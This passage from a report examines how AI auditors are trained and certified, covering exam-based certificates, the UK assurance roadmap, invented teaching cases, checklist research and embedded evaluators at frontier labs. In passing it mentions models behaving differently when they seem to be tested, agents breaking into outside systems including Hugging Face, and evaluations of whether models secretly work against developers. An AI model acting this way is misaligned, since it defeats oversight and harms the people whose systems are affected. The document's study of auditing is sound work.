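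BABL AI's project requires students to combine exercises from all five courses, which is closer to real work. IEEE's class for Lead Assessors is also practical. In IEEE's *Ready to lead an AI ethics assessment?*, participants learn to choose who should take part in an assessment, assess ethical risks, select evidence and explain the requirements to clients in plain language. Assessors do these things in real engagements, and examiners can't observe any of them through a multiple-choice exam.

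It is less clear how strictly IEEE judges the performance. According to an IEEE brochure for the 2023 version of the programme, candidates for the title of Authorised Assessor who had passed the exam submitted a written "Case for Competence", which a panel scored before interviewing them. Today participants earn the Lead Assessor credential on completing the class, and IEEE's descriptions mention no panel or interview. Only about 20 of the nearly 200 entries in IEEE's public registry show a credential beyond the basic certificate. IEEE also lets individual assessors submit their assessments of AI products, but warns that these are basic reviews and don't meet its requirements for certifying a product.

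None of the six issuers describes a test in which an examiner watches the candidate audit a real organisation or system. BABL AI's handbook says its training prepares people to work under a more experienced auditor and does not cover everything they would need to work unsupervised. Buyers should probably assume the same of the other certificates.

#### Missing pass rates and validation studies

The issuers' course pages, handbooks and exam guides contain no pass rates and cite no validation study comparing exam results with later performance on audits. A pass rate alone would be hard to interpret, since a high one could mean good teaching or an easy exam. A validation study would be much more useful, and researchers could, for example, give certified and uncertified auditors the same audit file containing known faults and count how many each group found. Without such a study, nobody can tell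 whether a person who scores 90% finds more problems than one who scores 70%, or than an experienced auditor who never took the exam.

There is some weaker evidence that the exams are sensibly built. PECB based its exam subjects on an analysis of the tasks auditors perform, survey results and an international guideline for auditing management systems. ISACA includes unscored trial questions, a common way to find bad questions before they count towards the score. These measures help an exam cover the right topics fairly, but they can't show that people who pass it are good at auditing.

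Accreditation would not guarantee that an exam tests the right skill either. ISO/IEC 17024 is the general standard for organisations that certify people, and PECB states that its scheme complies with it. ISACA's guide lists four of the association's certificates as accredited under this standard, but Advanced in AI Audit is not one of them. The American accreditor looks for openness, balance, consensus and due process in how an organisation runs its certificates.

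### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government said in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) that the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance was hard to determine, and that none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

The government had also worked with the Alan Turing Institute to study the skills AI auditors need. They found that assurance firms rely on in-house training because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. IEEE, for instance, charges non-members $1,448 for its self-study course and exam. All auditors need to know about risks, regulation and the sector in which they work. Those who audit governance need more leadership and strategic skill, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Existing certificates in privacy, data science or internal audit teach some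 of this, but the study found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing.

The roadmap considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance:

- *Certify or register people.* Individuals would show that they have the necessary skills and qualifications. Certification usually attests to expertise in a particular subject, while registration means that a recognised authority has assessed a person's skills and experience against professional standards.
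- *Certify methods.* A firm could obtain a quality mark for its way of doing a bias audit or a risk assessment.
- *Accredit firms.* UKAS would check that an assurance firm was competent, impartial and consistent.

The government chose to start with people rather than methods or firms. Best practice in testing AI is still developing, and the government feared that certifying methods now would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Certification could also be slow and expensive for small firms, and would make it harder for them to update a method later. General requirements for accrediting assurance firms would be hard to write because their services vary so much, and few suitable standards exist. UKAS was already piloting accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, but the government thought such efforts were too limited in scope to raise quality across the market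 soon.

A weakness in this reasoning is that writing an exam with defensible answers on a testing method is as hard as certifying the method if practitioners haven't agreed on how to test an AI system. The roadmap deals with this by delaying the exam. It calls first for a code of ethics and a description of the skills each role needs, then for certification or registration. The government thinks auditing would be a useful place to begin because it is more mature than other parts of AI assurance.

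#### The AI Assurance Consortium

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to do this preparatory work. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium, which has an initial term of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The other members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The trade association techUK runs an advisory group for industry.

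BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* divides the work into five streams, each of which should deliver something in the first year:

- a framework of the skills and competencies that assurance professionals need;
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who adopt it;
- requirements for the information that clients should give their assurers;
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' rules;
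- recommendations for building a formally recognised profession.

The last stream covers the choice between certification and registration, which is still open. techUK's *One year on* reports that work on the ethics code, the skills framework and the information requirements was under way by the roadmap's first anniversary. None of the planned deliverables mentions giving learners access to past audit findings. The information stream could help an auditor see a client's training data, for example, but it would not help a trainee elsewhere learn what that auditor found.

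BSI is helping to write the skills framework, which the government plans to use when it assesses whether suitable courses are available. It has a stake in the result because it sells a lead-auditor qualification. Its experience is valuable, and a framework written without any training provider might be impractical. But the consortium should make sure that the framework doesn't simply describe what its members already teach.

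### Whether certification is premature

The case for waiting appears in the roadmap itself, which concedes that setting up a regulated body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". Industry's own account of the field supports that concern. In techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the association describes a sector with no agreed competency framework, no clear career paths and no professional body to uphold standards. An exam written under those conditions might reward knowledge of one firm's methods. It could also mislead clients, who would see a certified auditor and assume that the profession had settled what a good audit is. (techUK itself supports the consortium and expects certification to follow once the framework and the code exist.)

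Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, argued for more urgency at a conference in Edinburgh in September 2026. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that Logan accepted much of the objection: people use the term "assurance" in different ways, and career routes are still developing. But Logan said that boards, governments and investors need assurance now, and that other professions built their qualifications and codes after society had learned, sometimes through harm, the risks of untested expertise. Logan pointed to that summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. In a BCS survey, four out of five members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. BCS isn't neutral, since it might well run such a scheme, but the demand it describes is real, and companies and governments will hire AI auditors whether or not anyone has agreed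 how to qualify them.

The strength of the objection depends on what the certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001 is a published standard, so an examiner can ask what it requires and mark the answer right or wrong. Independence, sampling and honest reporting are also old subjects that an AI auditor can study and be examined on today. The objection is much stronger when the certificate covers tests of a model's behaviour. For example, to write an exam question with one best answer, examiners would have to take a side in Chiodo and Steinhardt's dispute over sampling, and candidates would learn to repeat that answer.

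## Templates and invented cases as teaching material

Teachers who can't show real audit files give trainees blank forms to fill in and fictional companies to audit. The forms are much like the ones auditors use at work, but the fictional companies are poorer substitutes for real ones because the person who invents them has already decided what there is to find.

### What trainees are given

The agenda in BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Lead Auditor International Training* is fairly typical. Over five days, trainees work from an audit plan template and prepare the documents they would take into an audit, such as checklists. They learn to run the opening meeting, watch a video about auditing top management, then work through parts of the standard, including risk treatment and impact assessments. The trainer hands out extra documents for the exercises and role plays, and the course materials include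 the answers. Trainees also write an audit report as homework.

Training Camp, a company that teaches PECB's course in four days, publishes a more detailed syllabus. Trainees in its *ISO 42001 Auditor Boot Camp* judge how reliable a model's documentation is, draft an audit plan, interview the person responsible for an AI product, and write up nonconformities from a set of evidence. In the case studies, they compare a company's AI policy with the clause that governs it, audit the human oversight of a model in use, and present findings to management.

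Trainees learn to write a nonconformity in three parts: the evidence, the requirement and a statement of what is wrong. This form stops beginners from writing something like "oversight is weak", which the auditee could neither check nor correct.

The Global Skill Development Council (GSDC) sells a competing certificate. Its *Become a Certified ISO 42001 Lead Auditor* lists a toolkit of internal audit templates, an audit questionnaire, prompts for AI tools and 30 practice audits on subjects such as biased loan decisions and staff using AI without permission. Learners finish by auditing a simulated enterprise. GSDC encourages them to show the resulting reports to employers, which auditors could rarely do with reports from real audits.

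The toolkit also contains a "Top 100 Common ISMS Audit Non-Conformities list". ISMS stands for information security management system, so the title suggests the list comes from information-security audits rather than AI audits. Borrowing it makes some sense because ISO's management-system standards share much of their structure, and a company can neglect its internal audits or lose control of its documents in either field. ISO/IEC 42001 is also too new for anyone to have gathered a comparable record of AI failures, and many people taking these courses already audit information security. But a trainee who relied on the list would learn to spot a missing approval date and still be badly prepared for an impact assessment that overlooks the people a system rejects, a fault with no close equivalent in information-security audits.

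Course material can also contain simpler errors. GSDC's course page says the annex to ISO/IEC 42001 has 37 controls. The correct number is 38, as GSDC's *ISO 42001 Lead Auditor Success Kit* states.

### How a case is written

PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook* includes a full sample exam case. "Company A", which sells AI products, is in stage 1 of a certification audit, when auditors review documents and check whether the company is ready for the main visit. The audit team, led by John, finds that some documents lack version numbers and approval dates. The team looks at the site, including the use of personal protective equipment, but doesn't thoroughly assess the company's technology. It then gives the company its conclusions verbally. Five questions follow, each with three possible answers.

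Only one question concerns a fault in Company A, and the fault is already stated in the text. The candidate just has to decide whether the missing dates and version numbers would probably count as a minor nonconformity, a major one or an opportunity for improvement. The other four questions are about John's team, such as whether it should have put its conclusions in writing. None requires any knowledge of AI. The protective equipment is a strange thing to look for at an AI company, and may be left over from a case about another industry.

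The real exam may contain better cases, but candidates sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not discuss the questions with anyone. PECB's fictional companies are therefore confidential too. (The handbook does reveal that the exam is open-book and that every question has only three options, so a candidate who guesses well-nigh half of it still has an even chance of passing with 44 known answers.)

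A trainer who writes a case of this kind works backwards from the answer. An invented example shows the steps:

1. The trainer chooses a clause, here the requirement to assess how an AI system could affect people, and gives the fictional company a rule that staff must do this before launch.
2. The trainer invents a breach. The company released a chatbot on 3 March, and staff wrote the assessment on 20 May.
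3. The trainer leaves evidence for the trainee to find. The folder contains a dated release note and the dated assessment, and the product owner's script includes an admission that the team was in a hurry.
4. The trainer fixes the model answer, a nonconformity that cites both dates and the rule. The marking guide also settles whether it is minor or major.

Researchers who write cases for experiments sometimes take much more care. For *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, a study of how auditors judge the risk of fraud, Wood adapted a fictional client, a small publisher, from an auditing textbook. In the risky version, much of the managers' pay depended on fairly aggressive sales goals, and four executives from the chief executive's family sat on the seven-member board. In the safer version, managers earned fixed salaries and six of the seven directors came from outside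 the company.

Wood also wanted to include irrelevant details. To check that they were irrelevant, Wood had nine partners and managers from audit firms rate 16 facts by how much each would change their view of the fraud risk. Wood kept the six whose average effect rounded to zero, including the publisher's decision to drop one of its 11 holidays.

AI trainers could copy both ideas. Experienced auditors could confirm that a distracting detail is harmless, and a version of the company with no breach would let trainees practice concluding that nothing is wrong. If every exercise contains a breach, trainees can keep looking until they find it and never have to decide when they have looked enough.

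### What the model answer leaves out

A marker can only use a model answer if the evidence clearly supports it, so the trainer tends to remove anything that would make the evidence unclear. In the chatbot case, both dates are in the folder. A real company may not have kept a release note, or the only date on its assessment may be when someone last saved the file. The auditor then has to find another way to date the assessment, perhaps from emails or a meeting invitation, and decide how long to keep looking. PECB expects lead auditors to know when to give an auditee the benefit of the doubt, but trainees can hardly practise this if the evidence in the folder is always conclusive.

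Teaching material also usually leaves out irrelevant documents. A real product owner might send 200 files when asked for one, and the two that matter could be anywhere among them.

Role play is the best remedy for the cooperative witnesses in invented cases. A good trainer can play a manager who answers every question by reciting company policy, and the trainee can learn to ask for an example. But the trainer's job does not depend on the answer, whereas a real product owner may be protecting a bonus or a colleague. The script also contains an admission for the trainee to extract, while a real interview may not contain one.

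Disputes over scope are harder to stage. A company might argue that its chatbot falls outside the management system because a supplier built it. PECB's syllabus covers the difference between audit scope and management system scope, which a candidate can learn as two definitions. Telling a paying client that the chatbot has to stay in scope takes more skill. The writer of a short case will normally state the scope at the start, because the model answer fails if the trainee can reasonably argue that the chatbot is out of scope.

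Trainers also can't plant a fault they have never heard of. Until somebody noticed that AI models can behave differently depending on who seems to be testing them, no list of common nonconformities could have included that behavior. Models that researchers alter for auditing practice have the same limitation.

### A hiring tool with and without missing data

In another invented example, an employer's hiring tool selects 60 of 200 applicants in group A and 36 of 200 in group B. The impact ratio is 0.60, below the usual threshold of 0.80. The trainee records a finding, which anyone can check with basic arithmetic.

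Now add 60 applicants whose group nobody recorded, 30 of whom the tool selected. The ratio depends on where they belong:

| Assumption about the 60 | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60 of 200 (30.0%) | 36 of 200 (18.0%) | 0.60 |
| All belong to B | 60 of 200 (30.0%) | 66 of 260 (25.4%) | 0.85 |
| All belong to A | 90 of 260 (34.6%) | 36 of 200 (18.0%) | 0.52 |
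| Half belong to each, with 15 selected from each half | 75 of 230 (32.6%) | 51 of 230 (22.2%) | 0.68 |

If all 60 belong to B, the tool passes, but a trainee shouldn't rule out a finding for that reason alone. Assuming the tool selected half of the unknown applicants from each group, about nine in ten of the unknown applicants would have to belong to B for the ratio to reach 0.80. That would be surprising, since the known applicants are split equally between the groups.

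The assumption could be wrong. If the 30 selected applicants all belong to A and the 30 rejected ones all belong to B, the ratio falls to 0.40. Other ways of dividing these applicants between A and B would make the two groups' selection rates almost equal.

A good auditor would also notice that the tool selected 50% of the 60 applicants whose group is unknown and only 24% of the others, so something is different about those 60. They might have been referred by employees and never seen the form that asks about group membership, in which case the auditor should find out who gets referred. The auditor then has to decide whether the employer can lawfully recover the missing data, and whether to report one ratio, a range or no conclusion.

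The first version of the case tests arithmetic, while the second tests judgement. The second is much harder to mark because two competent auditors could write different reports about it, which is probably one reason exams favour the first. Trainers can take realistic figures from New York City's bias audit summaries.

### Experiments on checklists

Financial auditors have long used lists of warning signs for fraud, and researchers have tested whether these lists improve their judgement. In a 1989 experiment by Pincus, which Wood summarises, some auditors completed a questionnaire about possible signs of fraud and others did not. For a company with no fraud, the questionnaire made no significant difference. For a company with fraud, the auditors who used it did worse, rating the risk lower than those who didn't. Pincus suggested that they may have considered fewer of the relevant facts, or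 given reassuring facts more weight than the unaided auditors did.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, used a real fraud from the files of the American securities regulator. They asked 69 auditors to rate the risk of fraud and design an audit in response. Some received a standard risk checklist. Some also received a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of procedures much like the plan templates on AI courses. The researchers compared each auditor's procedures with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

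Auditors with the checklist again gave lower risk ratings. Those with a standard programme designed less effective procedures than those who started from scratch, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. Auditors who gave higher risk ratings did not design better procedures, but they were more willing to consult a specialist. If a checklist lowers auditors' risk ratings, it may also make them less likely to ask for help.

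Wood's own experiment tested how irrelevant details affect auditors' judgments of fraud risk. The participants were 140 senior auditors at four of the largest accounting firms, with an average of just over three years' experience. About half completed a checklist of 19 risk factors while reading about the publisher, and all then rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 9. Including irrelevant details in the case lowered checklist users' ratings by an average of 0.63 points but barely changed the other auditors' ratings. Wood's explanation is that a checklist encourages people to compare the client with a typical fraudulent company, so any detail that doesn't fit, even a cancelled holiday, seems to count against fraud.

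The figures for the risky publisher are especially relevant to training:

| Version of the risky case | Average rating with checklist | Average rating without |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| Irrelevant details added | 6.50 | 6.60 |

The checklist users were rightly more suspicious than their colleagues when they saw only relevant facts, but this advantage disappeared when irrelevant details were added. A teacher who tested a checklist only on cases without such details could easily conclude that it works. The comparison is suggestive at best, because each group had only 15 to 20 auditors and Wood's hypotheses concerned the effect of the irrelevant details. It also does not fit well with Pincus's result, since Wood's checklist users did not rate the risky company lower when they saw only relevant facts.

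Filling in a checklist may also make auditors less critical in general. *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2017) proposes that this can happen even if the list contains nothing relevant to the judgement they make next.

These experiments measured ratings and plans, and none tested whether auditors uncovered a fraud. Fraud also involves concealment, while a checklist works well for finding problems that nobody is hiding, such as a missing version number. The results are therefore more worrying for frontier audits, where a model or a manager may conceal a problem, than for routine document checks.

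### The case for templates

Most practitioners would not give up their checklists, with good reason. Barham, in an article for working auditors, notes that training courses, textbooks and standards all recommend them because auditors otherwise forget what to ask. Checklists also make audits more consistent, so a company's result depends less on who audits it. Barham concedes that some auditors rely on them too heavily and respond less to what they see.

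Some of the hostility to checklists is directed at one bad kind. Arter, who has written a book on auditing, thinks that many people hear "checklist" and imagine a 57-page list that repeats every requirement of a standard. Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, argue that some of the criticism from fraud research applies to generic lists whose users combine the answers by their own judgement. They expect better results from a list adapted to the client and the task, with a formal model for combining the answers into a rating. In medicine, Burian, Clebone and Dismukes (2018), in *More than a tick box*, recommend designing checklists around the people who use them, but the evidence that such lists reduce errors is mixed.

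Wood suggests that a senior auditor could complete the checklist and pass it to a manager, who would judge the risk. An earlier study had found that irrelevant information swayed less experienced auditors but not managers or partners.

The strongest reason to give trainees templates is that beginners have no experience to rely on instead. Wood's unaided auditors had years of practice and presumably a mental checklist. Someone who qualified in AI auditing last month has neither, and without a form might forget to ask for the impact assessments. None of the experiments shows that complete novices do better without help.

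A well-adapted checklist for the invented hiring tool would include questions about how many applicants have no recorded group and whether the tool selected them at the same rate as everyone else. With those two questions, even a beginner would probably have spotted the problem. But someone has to encounter the problem before they can write the questions, and an auditor who encounters it in a confidential audit may only be able to add them to their own firm's checklist.

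## How AI auditors get practice on real audits

A trainee on a real audit team sees the messy files and evasive interviewees that invented cases leave out. An international standard governs who may join or lead a management-system audit team. Frontier AI auditing has no equivalent, so the few organisations that do it decide for themselves whom to hire and how to train them.

### What a certification body must show

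ISO/IEC 42006 sets detailed competence requirements for auditors, which NABCB's checklist reproduces. Every auditor must have some of the required knowledge, but the team can divide up the rest, since one person is unlikely to know everything needed for an AI audit.

The certification body first defines the generic competence each job requires, including the jobs of choosing the audit team and reviewing its report. These requirements depend partly on the client's "technical area", which can be a field of AI such as image recognition, a use such as fraud detection, or a combination. If a hospital group uses one AI system to sort X-rays and another to detect false insurance claims, the audit team must cover both systems, and every member must understand the basic processes and risks of health care.

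Under the more specific requirements, every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing, and must know ISO/IEC 42001 and the stages of an AI system's life. The team as a whole must know all 38 controls in the annex, the methods of machine learning, and how to assess risks, impacts, data quality and bias. It must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the relevant part of the management system. If the X-ray tool had repeatedly ranked collapsed lungs as routine, for example, the auditors should be able to trace the errors to the failure to hold monthly error reviews. Of all the required skills, this is the closest to what auditors need to catch a real failure, and it is probably the hardest to learn on a course.

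Certification bodies must also check each auditor's background. An auditor needs:

- a university education or professional training at that level;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers AI management-system audits;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three full management-system audits, within the past five years.

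A more experienced auditor must supervise and evaluate those audits, but they don't have to involve AI, so an audit of a factory's quality procedures counts. Ten eight-hour days come to 80 hours, well below the 200 that PECB requires for its Auditor grade. The 80 hours may still be better evidence, because the supervising auditor has judged the work as well as confirmed the time.

If a certification body lacks some expertise, it can contract individually with outside experts, such as a radiologist or a machine-learning engineer. They must agree in writing to its confidentiality and impartiality rules and disclose any past or present relationship with the client. The certification body may not outsource the work to another organisation.

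A competent evaluator must also watch new auditors conduct an audit and judge whether they can apply what they know, which none of the personal certificates discussed earlier appears to require. After that, the certification body must keep monitoring its auditors by observing them on site from time to time, reading their reports, and collecting feedback from clients or the market. Client feedback is a doubtful measure because a company is unlikely to complain about an easy audit. Observation is much better because the evaluator can see whether the auditor accepts a vague answer or asks for an example, though an auditor who misses a fault can still pass if the evaluator misses it too.

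### Who supervises the first auditors

A new field lacks experienced auditors to supervise its trainees. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires a team leader to have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management-system audits, and to have gained experience under someone who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people could have qualified as supervisors when this rule came out in July 2025, because ISO/IEC 42001 was only 19 months old.

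The rule therefore temporarily lets three information-security audits against ISO/IEC 27001 replace the three AI audits. This is allowed for up to two years after the year of publication, presumably until the end of 2027. It is unclear from the wording whether this applies to the new team leader, the supervisor or both. On the loosest reading, someone who has audited only information security could supervise another person with the same background, who could then lead an AI audit. Both would still need the 24 hours of training and the year of work related to AI.

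This is a reasonable way to begin, since the alternative was to certify hardly anyone for several years. But supervisors can pass their weaknesses on to trainees. If the first team leaders are good at checking access controls but poor at judging impact assessments, their trainees will complete three AI audits the same way and then count as experienced supervisors themselves. A certification body could reduce this risk by putting an outside AI expert on its early teams.

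Frontier organisations have to solve the same problem without a transition rule. MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that AI safety organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones, so they turned away promising people. AI made this worse by raising the standard human contributors had to meet. The interviews covered AI safety work in general, but the shortage probably affects auditing at least as much, because a junior auditor's mistake can end up in a report that outsiders rely on.

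In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), US Representative Sara Jacobs describes a planned bill that would have the government do some of the auditing until enough private auditors are available. But the government would have to recruit from the same small group of people.

### How rarely a trainee meets a serious failure

Even a well-supervised trainee may wait years to see a serious failure. The true rate of serious failures in AI audits is unknown, but if, for illustration, 2% of audits contained one, the chance that ten audits in a row would contain none is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%. For 100 audits, the chance is still about 13%.

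An unnoticed failure teaches the trainee nothing. If audit teams notice only half of the serious failures, the trainee can learn from 1% of audits instead of 2%:

| Audits attended | Chance that none contains a serious failure | Chance that the team notices none, if teams notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 35 | 49% | 70% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% |

Three audits, the number in the first row, are enough to meet the experience requirement in ISO/IEC 42006. On these assumptions, about 19 in 20 newly qualified auditors would never have attended an audit with a serious failure in it. If the auditors miss a failure, the trainee may also come to believe that the method they used works well.

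The calculation treats every audit as equally risky. A firm could considerably improve its trainees' chances of seeing a serious failure by sending them to the clients most likely to have problems. If clients agree, it could also teach from audits the trainees didn't attend. A firm that conducts 500 audits a year would have about ten serious failures to learn from, while a trainee who attended ten of those audits would have only an 18% chance of seeing a serious failure.

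Minor nonconformities, such as missing approval dates and late reviews, are presumably common, so trainees soon get plenty of practice at finding them. An auditor may become quick and confident with these, and everyone, including the auditor, may wrongly take this as a sign of skill at finding major ones.

### Four routes into the work

#### From information-security auditing

ISO/IEC 42006 accepts both work experience and audits from information security, which makes that field the easiest route into management-system auditing. These auditors have seen real organisations fail to follow their own rules. They may have found former employees who could still log in, or a risk assessment that nobody had opened since the last audit. That experience is useful in an AI audit, where staff neglect procedures in much the same ways. But it includes few cases of a model that treats one group worse than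 another, or of an impact assessment that omits people the system affects.

Many security specialists also work as consultants and may end up auditing systems they helped to design, which would compromise their independence. A certification body is not allowed to advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or to conduct their internal audits. Individuals who have advised a client should normally wait two years before auditing it. However, a certification body can still audit the same company's information security as well, so an auditor who reports a major nonconformity in the AI system could put two contracts at risk.

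#### Joining a large firm

A large firm has more clients, so it has more failures to learn from. Big accountancy firms also already have a ladder of junior and senior posts that an AI audit practice could copy. But a newcomer may see only a small part of each audit. Someone who spends a year checking inventories of AI systems could be on a team that uncovers a serious failure and hear about it only when the report comes out.

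Large firms are now starting to evaluate frontier models too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a global consultancy, would evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will attack models to find their weaknesses, test their safeguards, and assess whether they pursue the goals their developers intended. The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model develop during training and question the people who build it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity. That could pay for a great deal of auditor training, although the announcement gives no number of trainees.

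Anthropic, the company being audited, will help pay for the evaluators' development. It acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic presents this as useful experience, and it probably is, but it also gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make the leading models, because its clients want to use them.

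#### Working in a small specialist firm

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the team will get unreleased models, training data, records of suspicious behaviour and conversations with researchers. On a team this small, even the most junior member is likely to see the important evidence. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire at the same time.

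Real audits often involve ambiguous evidence, which teaching cases rarely include. In its study of research speed at Anthropic, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. A junior researcher on that team could practise weighing evidence without an answer key.

Small firms depend heavily on a few companies for access, and the terms can be restrictive. Apollo may not publish anything it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be redacted, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements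 and the choice of partners, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a less independent role. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator has a conflict of interest if its client might buy it, even if it behaves perfectly.

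METR's investigation of one of the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, attracted similar criticism. In a hostile blog post, *METR DFIR Role*, Ottenheimer (2026) objects that METR worked on OpenAI's premises with data assembled by OpenAI, and used about $400,000 in computing credits donated by OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to redact the report. On the first two visits, the investigators had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected; they received the full set on the third. METR itself disclosed much of this. For a newcomer, the investigation was still a rare chance to study a serious failure in detail, but it offered little practice in detecting one because everybody already knew the failure had happened.

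#### Coming from an AI laboratory

People who have worked on a developer's safety team have probably seen more frontier model failures than anyone else, including some the company never made public. They also know how companies discover these failures, and which records or colleagues to ask about.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), former Anthropic researcher Joe Benton announces a move to METR and argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety.

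The usual concern about auditors recruited from AI companies is that they will go easy on their old employer. They may still own shares in it, have close friends there, or hope to return. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and specifies that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Recruits can sell their shares but may still have close friends at the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. A long cooling-off period can make recruits less useful, because their inside knowledge of how a company trains its models may be out of date within a year.

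Benton's essay suggests that auditors could also be biased against the companies they audit. Someone who left a company because they thought the industry takes too many risks is unlikely to be a lenient auditor, but the company being audited may doubt their fairness. A mixed team is the best protection against either bias, if there are enough people to form one.

### The shortage of frontier auditors

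Irwin reported in November 2026 that too few people had the skills to do the kind of auditing lawmakers were proposing, and that training more might take longer than many realised. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law professor who teaches some of those skills, told Irwin that very few people could answer both the technical questions and the related ones about how a company governs itself.

The most demanding proposal is in Massachusetts, where a bill before the legislature would require a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. Suppose each evaluation needs six people for four months, as many as Apollo is sending to OpenAI. Each team would finish one evaluation just as the next was due to begin, so six developers with one model each would need roughly 36 full-time evaluators all year, not counting the people doing compliance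 audits. The number could be much lower if the evaluations were lighter, or higher if each company had several models to assess.

METR, probably the best-known organisation in the field, had 35 employees in August. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger, and that it could raise the money but couldn't find the people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Ottenheimer quotes a job advertisement for a cyber incident investigator with a salary of up to $578,583.

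METR's finances support Barnes's account. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would cover salaries of $503,000 for about 140 people for a year, though METR also has other costs, such as computing. High pay can attract people from AI companies, but in the short run it mostly moves experienced people between organisations rather than creating more of them, and it may leave smaller organisations with fewer people who can teach.

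In October, METR placed six employees, about a sixth of METR's August staff, inside Anthropic. They have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

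Placements like this could be the best training available in frontier auditing, because evaluators can see problems that disappear or become harder to find by the time a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in making this argument because it wants to do this work, but the incident's timing supports the claim. An auditor who had only tested finished models would have had no practice with such failures.

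The same placement makes it harder for trainees to stay independent. Edwards's warning about cultural capture applies especially to newcomers, who may have no other workplace to compare with the auditee's. A trainee whose first experience of AI safety is at Anthropic may come to see Anthropic's practices as normal. An organisation could limit this by moving trainees between companies, but each developer would then have to trust them with its secrets soon after they had worked at a competitor. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

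### A proposal for tiered accreditation

In January 2026, before the accord and the Illinois act increased demand, Brundage and colleagues proposed an accreditation programme for frontier auditors. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity, information security or testing model capabilities. Organisations could also earn accreditation, based on their qualified staff and quality management. Governments might require this accreditation before buying AI services.

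The proposal would also let beginners without accreditation work on audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis, and learn from colleagues. Where no single organisation has all the necessary skills, several could form a team under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. For example, a biologist could test whether a model gives dangerous advice while an experienced auditor from another firm interviews the managers who approved its release. Each would see how the other works. But each might also assume the other has checked something when neither has, which is why the lead auditor's responsibility matters so much.

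Brundage and colleagues see universities as a promising source of recruits. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors already have many of the technical skills, and some would welcome the experience and extra income. Keeping them independent is harder, because a student who audits a developer this year may well want a job there next year. A strict cooling-off period would prevent such a quick move, but it would also discourage many potential recruits.

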